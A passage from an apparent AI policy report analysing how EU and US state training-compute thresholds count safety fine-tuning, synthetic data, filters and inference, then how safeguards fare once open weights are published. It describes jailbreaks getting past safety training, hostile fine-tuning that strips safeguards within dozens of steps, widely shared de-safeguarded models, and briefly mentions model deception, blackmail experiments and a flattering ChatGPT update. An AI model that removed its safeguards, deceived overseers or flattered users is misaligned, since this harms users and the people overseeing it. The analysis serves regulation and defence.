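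One of those other reasons could be a large amount of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high threshold, such as a tenth of the one that applies to the original developer, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the European Union. Reaching it would mean fine-tuning the example model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $1 million. Removing the model's safety training would take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule about knowingly weakening safeguards would have to cover most of the dangerous cases. It would not cover the example model, whose 9×10^24 FLOP falls just below the EU threshold. If compute alone decided which models were regulated, people who modified this one would be exempt whatever they did.

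The proposal avoids the mistake that Laufer and colleagues warn about, since it never puts a weak duty on the specialist alone. The two papers disagree more about what the specialist lacks. In Laufer and colleagues' game, it lacks only a reason to invest, so a legal minimum is enough. Williams and colleagues think that many modifiers also lack knowledge and access, so a minimum would mostly produce paperwork unless the developer also had to share information about the model. Their view seems the more realistic one for a small company that rents a model, but it is less convincing for a large company with its own engineers and a copy of the weights.

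Neither paper covers a company that uses a model without modifying it. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist can make the product safer but cannot turn a safeguard off. Williams and colleagues exclude unmodified use. An airline that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company and never turns on the filters has modified nothing, so the duties Williams and colleagues propose for modifiers would not apply to it.

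## Which safety work counts towards a legal compute threshold?

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example model is just below this threshold, at 9×10^24 FLOP. Safety work can push a model over the threshold only if the law counts that work as training.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Developers below the threshold have lighter duties, such as keeping technical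 documentation and a copyright policy. For models that generate text, these duties start at about 10^23 FLOP, and the example model uses ninety times that amount.

### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preface, this includes activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The detailed rules are in paragraphs 117 to 125 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly contributes to updating its parameters.

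Safety fine-tuning counts because it updates the parameters, and the Commission's guidelines make no exception based on an update's purpose. The Commission will enforce the Act according to those guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A developer could therefore argue with some force that the recital covers only work meant to make a model more capable, and that training it to refuse requests does the opposite. But an exception for safety work would be hard to apply, because the same training run often serves both usefulness and safety, and a developer could relabel much of its ordinary training as safety work.

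Developers must also count the forward passes that generate private training data, including samples they later discard. Much of the newer safety training depends on such data. The count includes generating the reasoning examples that developers discard in deliberative alignment, and Claude's rewriting of answers in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. The model's own attempts during reinforcement learning are also private, generated data. The Commission doesn't mention these attempts by name, but the compute used to generate them almost certainly counts.

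Counting the compute used to generate training samples can make the legal total several times larger than the fine-tuning alone. If the model writes its own samples and the developer keeps one in ten, the total is more than four times as large.

A developer can't avoid the count by training a safer copy of the model and averaging the two sets of weights, because the compute used to produce both sets counts. Training with less precise numbers makes each operation less demanding but doesn't lower the count, because the Commission counts all operations equally.

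The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model as part of one lifecycle, beginning with the large pre-training run, and expects the developer to track the total compute throughout. If users discover a fault and the developer fine-tunes the model to correct it, the developer adds the fine-tuning compute to the original 9×10^24 FLOP.

### What the Commission leaves out

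Compute used for purely diagnostic tests doesn't count towards the threshold, however much testing a developer does. The Commission's examples are evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But if red-teamers have the model produce thousands of harmful answers and the developer uses the transcripts for adversarial training, the transcripts become private training data, and the compute used to generate them presumably counts.

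OpenAI's misuse test on gpt-oss-120b involved fine-tuning, but only of unreleased copies, so it probably doesn't count towards the released model's compute total.

Developers can also leave out research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments in generating data. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8, and most of those attempts would probably fall under this exception. The boundary is not very clear, because samples discarded from a successful dataset count but an entire failed dataset doesn't, and the developer decides how to describe its work.

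Training auxiliary models is also exempt. The Commission names reward models, such as the preference models used in training on human feedback. It doesn't say how to treat the compute used to run a reward model. If the reward model is as large as the main model and reads each answer once, scoring the answers takes about as much compute as writing them. Under the general rule, that compute would probably count when the scores help make the main model more capable, but a developer could reasonably argue either way about scores that reward only refusals.

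In distillation, a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, called its parent. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent (paragraph 122). A law-firm summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), states that the original model's compute counts for both distilled and quantised versions. This is correct only for quantisation, which stores the same weights less precisely, because the Commission counts the training behind any weights that a new model takes over. The summary concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but there the Commission counts even less, only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The mistake may come from the broad idea of a lifecycle, which treats a developer's later versions as part of the same model.

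The exemption covers only the parent model's training. If the parent model generates private examples of safe behaviour for the smaller model, the compute used to generate them counts. That compute would be exempt if the examples were published, because the Commission doesn't count the generation of public synthetic data. For the same reason, a developer that fine-tunes a model on the published STAR-1 dataset has to count only the compute used for fine-tuning.

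The guidelines don't mention separately trained safety classifiers, such as Anthropic's filters for questions about weapons. Training these classifiers probably doesn't count, because it doesn't change the main model's weights or improve its capabilities. Classifiers also resemble reward models, since both score text written by another model, although reward models help to train the main model and filters are used only after training. Activation probes probably don't count either, even though training one requires running the main model on thousands of examples.

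Removing dangerous text from the training data is harder to classify. Running a classifier with 1 billion parameters over the example model's 15 trillion tokens would take 3×10^22 FLOP, or a third of one per cent of the training run's compute. Filtering updates no parameters, and its purpose here is to keep the model from learning something. But developers also filter data to make their models more capable, and the same software can serve both purposes at once.

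Once the model is serving users, the compute used for filters, monitors and extra reasoning doesn't count, because it isn't part of training. Whether the same computation counts depends on its purpose. If the example model writes eight answers to a customer's question and the software shows the best one, the compute doesn't count. If the model writes the same eight answers in the laboratory and the developer trains it on the best one, the compute used to write all eight counts.

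### One definition in three American states

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than that amount of computing power. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, so safety fine-tuning clearly counts.

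New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider reach. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the governor signed in December 2025, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from those at a compute cost above $5 million. At the rental price used for the example model, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so the $100 million minimum would have excluded few models above the compute threshold. The distillation rule could have mattered much more. The example model cost about $9 million to train, so New York would have regulated it, despite its modest size, if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

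Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the amendments of March 2026 replaced both tests with California's language. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is nearly identical to that of SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, had the same sentence about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Maldonado reports that the final definition matches California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also need a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither of the other states requires.

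The shared definition has no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so two careful developers could report different totals for the same work. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models, distillation or testing, and it allows no margin of error. The words "trained using" suggest that tests, separate classifiers and ordinary use fall outside the total. Private training data may or may not count, because a developer has to generate the data before training on it, but generating it isn't itself fine-tuning.

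In the table, "probably" marks an inference from the general wording of the rules.

| Safety work | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning, before or after release | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning for safety | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private training data, including discarded samples | Counted | Unclear |
| Writing training data that the developer publishes | Not counted | Unclear |
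| Removing dangerous text from the training data | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Unclear |
| Running a reward model during training | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Not counted | Probably not counted |
| Training a separate safety classifier or probe | Probably not counted | Probably not counted |
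| Filters, monitors and extra reasoning during use | Not counted | Not counted |

Apart from the threshold, New York's law also treats the two kinds of safety work differently in its reporting rules. A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large round of safety training after release might well be a substantial modification, while a new filter probably wouldn't be, because it leaves the model unchanged. The burden is small, since the model card that most large developers already publish can serve as the report.

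### How many models are over each line

The EU's threshold is still 10^25 after the recent amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

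The argument for updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that it no longer covers only a small group of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least that much compute, and 22 more that it can't confidently rule out. The list stops in mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher now. Only two models on the list exceed the American threshold: xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

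Many models will soon exceed the American threshold of 10^26 too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slower scenario gave about 10 and its faster one about 80. These totals count a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, so a law that counted each released version separately would cover more.

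Many of the training compute figures for individual models are rough. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider using it could not tell whether a developer's total included an extra 1 per cent for safety.

### Does the count discourage safety training?

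Suppose again that the example model's developer spends 1 per cent of the original training compute on safety training, which is probably an overestimate. The model's total rises from 9.0 to 9.09×10^24 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 would take extra compute equal to about 11 per cent of the original run, so eleven such rounds would leave the model just short. The developer would need about a thousand rounds to reach the American threshold.

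Generating the training data can bring a model closer to the EU threshold. If the 1 per cent covers only the final training, and the model wrote ten samples for each one the developer kept, generating them adds 3×10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 9.39×10^24. At the same ratio, the model would reach the threshold once the final training used 2.6 per cent as much compute as the original run. That is more than Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for all fine-tuning, but developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model may write many answers for each useful training example. The developer could bring the total back to 9.09×10^24 by publishing the data, though few companies would want to publish working jailbreaks.

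Both amounts are small compared with the error the Commission allows in compute estimates. A developer may use any estimation method that it honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. On a total of 9.09×10^24 FLOP, that is 2.7×10^24 FLOP in either direction, or thirty times the compute used for safety training.

Safety training that adds 1 per cent to a model's compute changes its legal status only if the model was between 9.9×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP beforehand. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the order of magnitude around the threshold, about one in 230 would fall in that range. The real share could be higher, because some developers may aim to finish just below the threshold. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI found above it, five had estimates of 1.0 or 1.1×10^25 FLOP. But a developer that plans to finish just below can make room for safety training by cutting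 pre-training by 1 per cent, which should reduce the model's capability very little. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before pre-training starts, so they can plan for this.

The incentive is worse when the need for safety training appears late. A model might finish pre-training at 9.95×10^24 FLOP and then fail a test for deception. It would be too late to shorten pre-training, and a thorough correction might take the model over the threshold. The developer would then have a reason to make a smaller correction or to add a filter, which may not work against deception. The report's example model has enough room to avoid this problem, but a model planned closer to the threshold would not.

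The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute total exceeds the threshold. Grok-3 is at an estimated 46 times the threshold, so the developer of a model at 1.01 times would seem to have a good case, but it would have to fulfil the stricter duties while the Commission decided.

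The Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exempt a model that has high-impact capabilities. Neither safety training nor a filter can therefore take such a model out of the stricter category, though both can help the developer meet the duties that come with it. This is sensible, because the category is meant to make developers keep checking that their safeguards work. But it means that safety training can add to the compute counted towards the threshold without helping to exempt the model.

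A filter doesn't add to the compute counted towards the legal threshold, however much it uses. Serving 100 trillion tokens on the example model takes 2×10^25 FLOP. With the 23.7 per cent overhead of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, the developer would use another 4.7×10^24 FLOP on safety, more than fifty times the compute of the 1 per cent safety training.

In principle, a developer near the threshold could keep its total down by replacing some safety training with a filter, but the price makes this unattractive. The training would cost about $90,000 in compute, while the filter would cost $4.7 million over those 100 trillion tokens. Even a filter with an overhead of 1 per cent would cost $200,000. Neither filter would replace training against faults that no filter has a rule for. The threshold therefore gives most developers only a weak reason to avoid safety training, and close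 to none under the American laws. The reason is strongest for a developer that planned to finish within a per cent or two of the EU threshold and discovers late that its model needs more safety training.

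## Do training-compute thresholds miss safety work done at inference?

No legal threshold counts the compute a model uses while serving people, whether for a filter or for longer reasoning. Critics make two complaints. The first is that extra inference can make a model more capable, and so more dangerous, without bringing it closer to a threshold. The second is that a developer that runs expensive filters has the same legal status as one with an equally large model and no filters. Measurements of models show roughly how serious the first problem is. The seriousness of the second depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold.

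### Capability that the count leaves out

Inference compute also affects what a model can do, so a model below a training-compute threshold may match one above it. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known version of this capability argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (February 2025, revised October 2025). His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The smaller training run is a tenth of the EU threshold, and the larger one is ten times the American threshold.

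The example concerns inference in deployment, where no law counts the compute. Ord treats inference used in training separately.

Using 10,000 times as much inference is impractical for a large service but affordable for somebody with one important question. A 1,000-token exchange on the example model costs about $0.0002 in compute, so one with 10,000 times as much costs $2, and one with 100,000 times as much costs $20. At $2 each, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would pay $200 million a day. Ord expects people to start by using very large multiples on a few important tasks. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers.

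Sara Hooker had already criticised thresholds on broader grounds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. On that view, even a perfect count of training compute would be a poor guide to danger, because nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale.

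*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, is more favorable to thresholds. It examines four ways for a developer to get more capability from less training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one, enlarging one, and using more inference compute than usual. The European Commission's later guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning and for training any weights that a new model takes over. This solves much of the problem for fine-tuned, reused and enlarged models, but no similar rule exists for inference in deployment.

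### How much inference replaces training

How far a developer can exploit this gap depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. In 2023, before companies sold reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that a developer could, within limits, save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

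In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the rate again from public test results. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by the number of tokens they wrote during a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is 25-fold, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

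The table shows how much extra inference each rate implies. The last column assumes that the rate stays the same however far a developer cuts training.

| Exchange rate | Extra inference per order of magnitude of training saved | To replace 90% of training compute | To replace 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1 to 2 orders | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |
| Ord's example | 1.3 orders | 22 times | 10,000 times |
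| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 1.4 orders | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.2 orders | 14 times | 3,000 times |

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the results slightly undermine Ord's example. The exchange rate is almost the same as the one Ord assumed, so the better objection is that developers may not be able to keep replacing training compute with inference at that rate. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla studied, scores stopped rising once models had written a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. A developer that can replace 90 per cent of its training compute with inference may therefore be unable to replace 99.9 per cent of it.

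Ord also acknowledges these plateaus but expects developers to make them occur at higher levels of compute. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest the same trend, because on most tests newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

The exchange rate is uncertain in both directions. It is measured in tokens, and a token takes less compute on a smaller model. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by shrinking the parameters and the data by the same factor, each falls by a factor of about 3.2. Writing 14 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute, and writing 25 times as many takes about eight times as much. Substituting inference for training may therefore take less compute than the token rate suggests. But each group of models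 covered half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models in groups nominally ten times apart could differ by anything from 3 to 32 times. For most closed models, the training compute was itself an estimate.

Inference also seems to be a worse substitute for training on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test of models as agents, the smaller model gained more. This is encouraging, because making a weapon is a long, hard task. But the comparison used only two reasoning settings for each model, and few of the tests in the study resemble serious misuse.

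The study also left out repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and someone keeps the best. Ord says extra inference helps most when people can check an answer objectively. Attackers often can, by running each attempt to see whether it works. The plateaus in single attempts may therefore be a poor guide to how far an attacker could get with thousands of attempts.

The evidence supports a gap of roughly one order of magnitude on some tasks, and gives much less support to Ord's gap of three orders of magnitude. Even the smaller gap matters for a model near a threshold. With 14 to 25 times as many tokens, the example model might match a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the EU threshold. If answers make up nearly all of each exchange, a million exchanges would cost $2,800 to $5,000 in compute instead of $200. Companies could sell exchanges at that cost, since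 Amazon's customers already pay $19,250 for a million exchanges on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the inference happens during training

Inference used in training could have a larger effect, because the developer can build on its results. Ord describes iterated distillation and amplification, in which the developer gives a model a lot of inference compute so that it produces better answers than usual, then trains a new model to produce those answers without the extra compute. The developer then gives the new model extra compute and repeats the process.

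Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of positions before each move, and then learned to predict the moves the search chose. After 40 days it reached an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search it still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, because much of the benefit of inference-time search had ended up in the weights.

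Go is much easier to learn through self-play than most work is, because it has clear rules and a definite winner. In October 2025, Ord knew of no laboratory that had used the process successfully on language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether any had done so since, but found that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling about 73-fold a year. Other calculations gave rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so the cost is clearly falling but the rate is uncertain. Cheaper inference makes it easier to produce the training examples that the process needs.

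The EU counts this inference when the examples are private, and Ord expects it to push such models over the threshold. Whether it does depends on how much inference is used. If the example model wrote 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, the total would rise by 2×10^22 FLOP, about 0.2 per cent. A developer could gain a good deal of capability from those solutions and remain below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even with this compute counted.

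Ord's other concern is secrecy. The EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could keep improving a model that only its own staff use. California covers part of this gap. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their most advanced models internally. They must send summaries of those assessments to a state agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

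### What the EU requires of safeguards in use

A training-compute threshold determines which developers have duties. It doesn't measure how safe a model is, just as a law requiring audits of companies above a certain turnover doesn't measure how honest their accounts are.

Changing the threshold to reflect spending on filters would cause new problems. If the compute for filters counted towards the total, a developer could take on legal duties by protecting its users. If it were subtracted from the total, developers would have a reason to run wasteful filters. A law that rewarded compute spent on filters would have favoured Anthropic's first classifiers over its newer ones, which use about a twenty-ninth as much compute with no sign that they protect less well.

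It makes more sense to ask what developers above the threshold must do. In the EU, these developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its rules on dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. The central rule, Measure 5.1, requires safety measures appropriate to the risk and robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, given how the developer releases the model. Examples include filtering training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to approved users.

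The Code doesn't require any of these examples or set a minimum overhead, so a developer may choose safety training, filters or both. But a highly capable hosted model would probably need a filter to meet the standard. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that got past Claude's safety training, and a developer with similar results would find it hard to argue that safety training alone was robust enough.

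The Code also covers capability gained at inference. Developers must test a model with at least as much skill and effort as the people who might misuse it, and the Code mentions adjusting the compute available during the test. They must update their risk report if an increase in inference compute materially undermines their case that the model is safe enough. If the increase is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. A developer that greatly extends its model's reasoning may therefore have to repeat its risk assessment even though the weights and total training compute haven't changed.

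Some criticism of existing law overlooks these rules. *The Inference Gap*, a paper on AI governance, identifies three problems that it says current frameworks don't address: developers can combine a small training run with a lot of inference, tests at a fixed amount of inference can miss abilities that appear with more, and hidden reasoning makes models hard to audit. The EU threshold does have the first problem. Under the Code, developers must take inference compute into account in their tests, give independent evaluators access to the chain of thought where one exists, and tell the EU's AI Office about important changes in the risk, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. These rules address the other two problems, though they may prove inadequate, especially when models reason without writing anything down.

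Measure 8.2 of the Code comes closest to a rule about spending. It requires a company's top management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. Those resources must include computing, and the amount must be appropriate to the risk. The Code doesn't specify what amount is appropriate or how to divide it between training and inference. An executive responsible for preventing misuse could presumably use the allocation for filters, monitors or more safety training.

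Companies have little guidance on what counts as enough resources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the rule on resources but concentrates on who should be responsible for what, which its authors thought most needed clarifying. The Code is a little more specific about testing. Under it, evaluators need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The Code gives no similar guidance for the safeguards that run every day afterwards.

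### What California makes binding

California leaves more of the choice to developers. Most of SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points out. These companies must publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards in response, and decide before releasing a model whether the safeguards are good enough. SB 53 doesn't mention filters or any other particular safeguard.

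The company must also follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to run a filter becomes legally binding. The company can still withdraw the promise without anyone's permission, but it has to publish the changed framework within 30 days and give a reason.

How much the law protects people therefore depends on how specific the frameworks are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' policies with Measure 5.1, describes one framework that gives fine-tuning and misuse filtering only as examples of what the company might do. A company with such a framework could stop using a filter without violating it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based partly on the EU Code and SB 53. That sample framework requires safeguards such as training-data filtering and staged access, along with monitoring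 after release.

Developers also keep some commitments outside the documents that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said it met the voluntary standard for its more dangerous models by running classifiers that blocked harmful exchanges as they happened, using more powerful ones afterwards to look for jailbreaks, and paying outsiders to report weaknesses. SB 53 would enforce such a commitment only if Anthropic repeated it in its SB 53 framework.

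OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that practices beyond current legal requirements remain in its Preparedness Framework, an older company policy.

Enforcement is weak too. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular problem for filters, because a company can weaken one by changing a setting, and outsiders wouldn't see the change. A public model card can at least describe a model's safety training, and outsiders can test the result for as long as that version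 is available.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that US state laws on frontier AI tend to follow existing industry practice. SB 53 is therefore more likely to stop large companies from quietly dropping their safeguards than to make them spend more. That is still useful, because a filter costs money every day and a company under pressure to cut costs could switch it off at any time.

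### Three models below the threshold

These rules don't apply to models below the thresholds, such as the example model. Suppose its developer runs a filter as good as Anthropic's newest, at 1 per cent overhead. The developer gets no legal credit for the filter, but it also has no heavier duties that credit could reduce. The weakness is that the EU Code doesn't oblige it to keep the filter. At the traffic used throughout, the developer could save $90,000 over 450 days by switching the filter off, without having to explain the decision to a regulator.

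A second developer that releases an identical model without a filter has the same legal status, although its model is much easier to misuse. The problem is worse if the model reasons at length, because it may then be as capable as some models well above the EU threshold. The European Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk, but only after learning how capable it was. California has no such power, and SB 53 makes reports of serious safety incidents optional for models below its threshold. In the law's findings, legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might in future pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

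The hardest case is a developer that follows OpenAI's monitorability findings and chooses a smaller model that reasons for longer because it is easier to monitor. Suppose the developer could train either the example model or one with twice as many parameters on the same data. Training the larger model would take 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold. If the exchange rate from the science questions holds, the example model could match the larger one by writing 2.2 to 2.6 times as many tokens. Because each token would take half as much compute, inference would take only 12 to 32 per cent more compute in total.

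At 100 million exchanges a day, the saving in training compute would cover the extra inference for about two to five years. The developer would save money, get reasoning that a monitor could read, and avoid the stricter duties. In this case, the threshold encourages a choice that is good for safety.

However, readable reasoning protects people only if somebody reads it. Above the threshold, the Code requires monitoring after release and lists monitoring hidden chains of thought as one method. Below the threshold, the developer can leave the reasoning unread. The law would treat a company that chose the smaller model for safety the same as one that chose it only to avoid regulation, because both would report the same training compute. Under the American laws, the choice makes no difference, since the smaller and larger models are both far below 10^26.

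### The case for a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. If a threshold only picks out models for closer testing, as Heim and Koessler intended, it doesn't have to measure risk well, provided that the most dangerous models are usually above it. Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds either, because models with a lot of training compute also benefit from more inference, and the most capable models will probably continue to use a lot of both. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this. (They come from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds, but Villalobos and Atkinson had found a similar exchange rate.)

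This defence works well for a threshold that includes some harmless models, since closer testing can identify them and allow their duties to be reduced. It works less well for a threshold that misses dangerous models, because those models may never be tested more closely. Anthropic's two-stage filter has the same weakness, since the second classifier doesn't check anything the low-compute probe misses. A threshold that serves as a first filter should therefore be fairly low.

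In Europe, much of the pressure is to raise the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the stricter duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and suggested raising the threshold, among other remedies. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would keep the number of companies covered small. But a model just below the new threshold could use 14 to 25 times as many tokens at inference to match some models trained with almost 10^27 FLOP, and its developer would have none of the stricter duties unless the Commission stepped in.

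California will have to consider the same trade-off. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. According to AGORA's text, the department is to aim for definitions that developers can apply early, preferably before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets both aims fairly well, but inference compute meets neither because it depends on how people use the model after its release.

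## Which safeguards survive when a model's weights are published?

If the developer of the example model publishes its weights, people can download a file of 100 billion numbers and run it with freely available software. The developer's filters, account checks and misuse monitoring are separate programs on its own computers, so they aren't in the file. The developer could publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Spending on inference-time safeguards therefore protects only the copies that people choose to run with them.

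Publishing also limits the developer's power to correct mistakes. OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT update that flattered users, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a corrected model, but nobody would have to switch to it.

Safety training comes with the download because its effects are stored in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can make the safeguard fail. The amount of further training that a safeguard in the weights withstands before it fails is called its tamper resistance. Researchers usually measure this in tokens or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of text.

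### How little it takes to undo safety training

According to Casper and colleagues, even the best safety fine-tuning and unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could spend more than a million dollars on human comparisons and lose much of the benefit to someone with a very small budget. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences, and found at least one highly effective attack on each that left most of the model's general ability intact.

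This is likely because a model learns most of what it knows in pre-training. Safety training mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge, without removing it, so an attacker only has to change its behaviour back.

Most people who want an unsafe model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

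### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers can try to make safety training last by including the attack in the training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats three steps:

1. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would.
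2. It measures how much of the unwanted ability the copy has regained.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would regain less, while keeping the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.

The results depended heavily on the measure used in the second step. When the researchers rewarded a high error rate in the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its guesses across many possible next tokens. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of attack steps.

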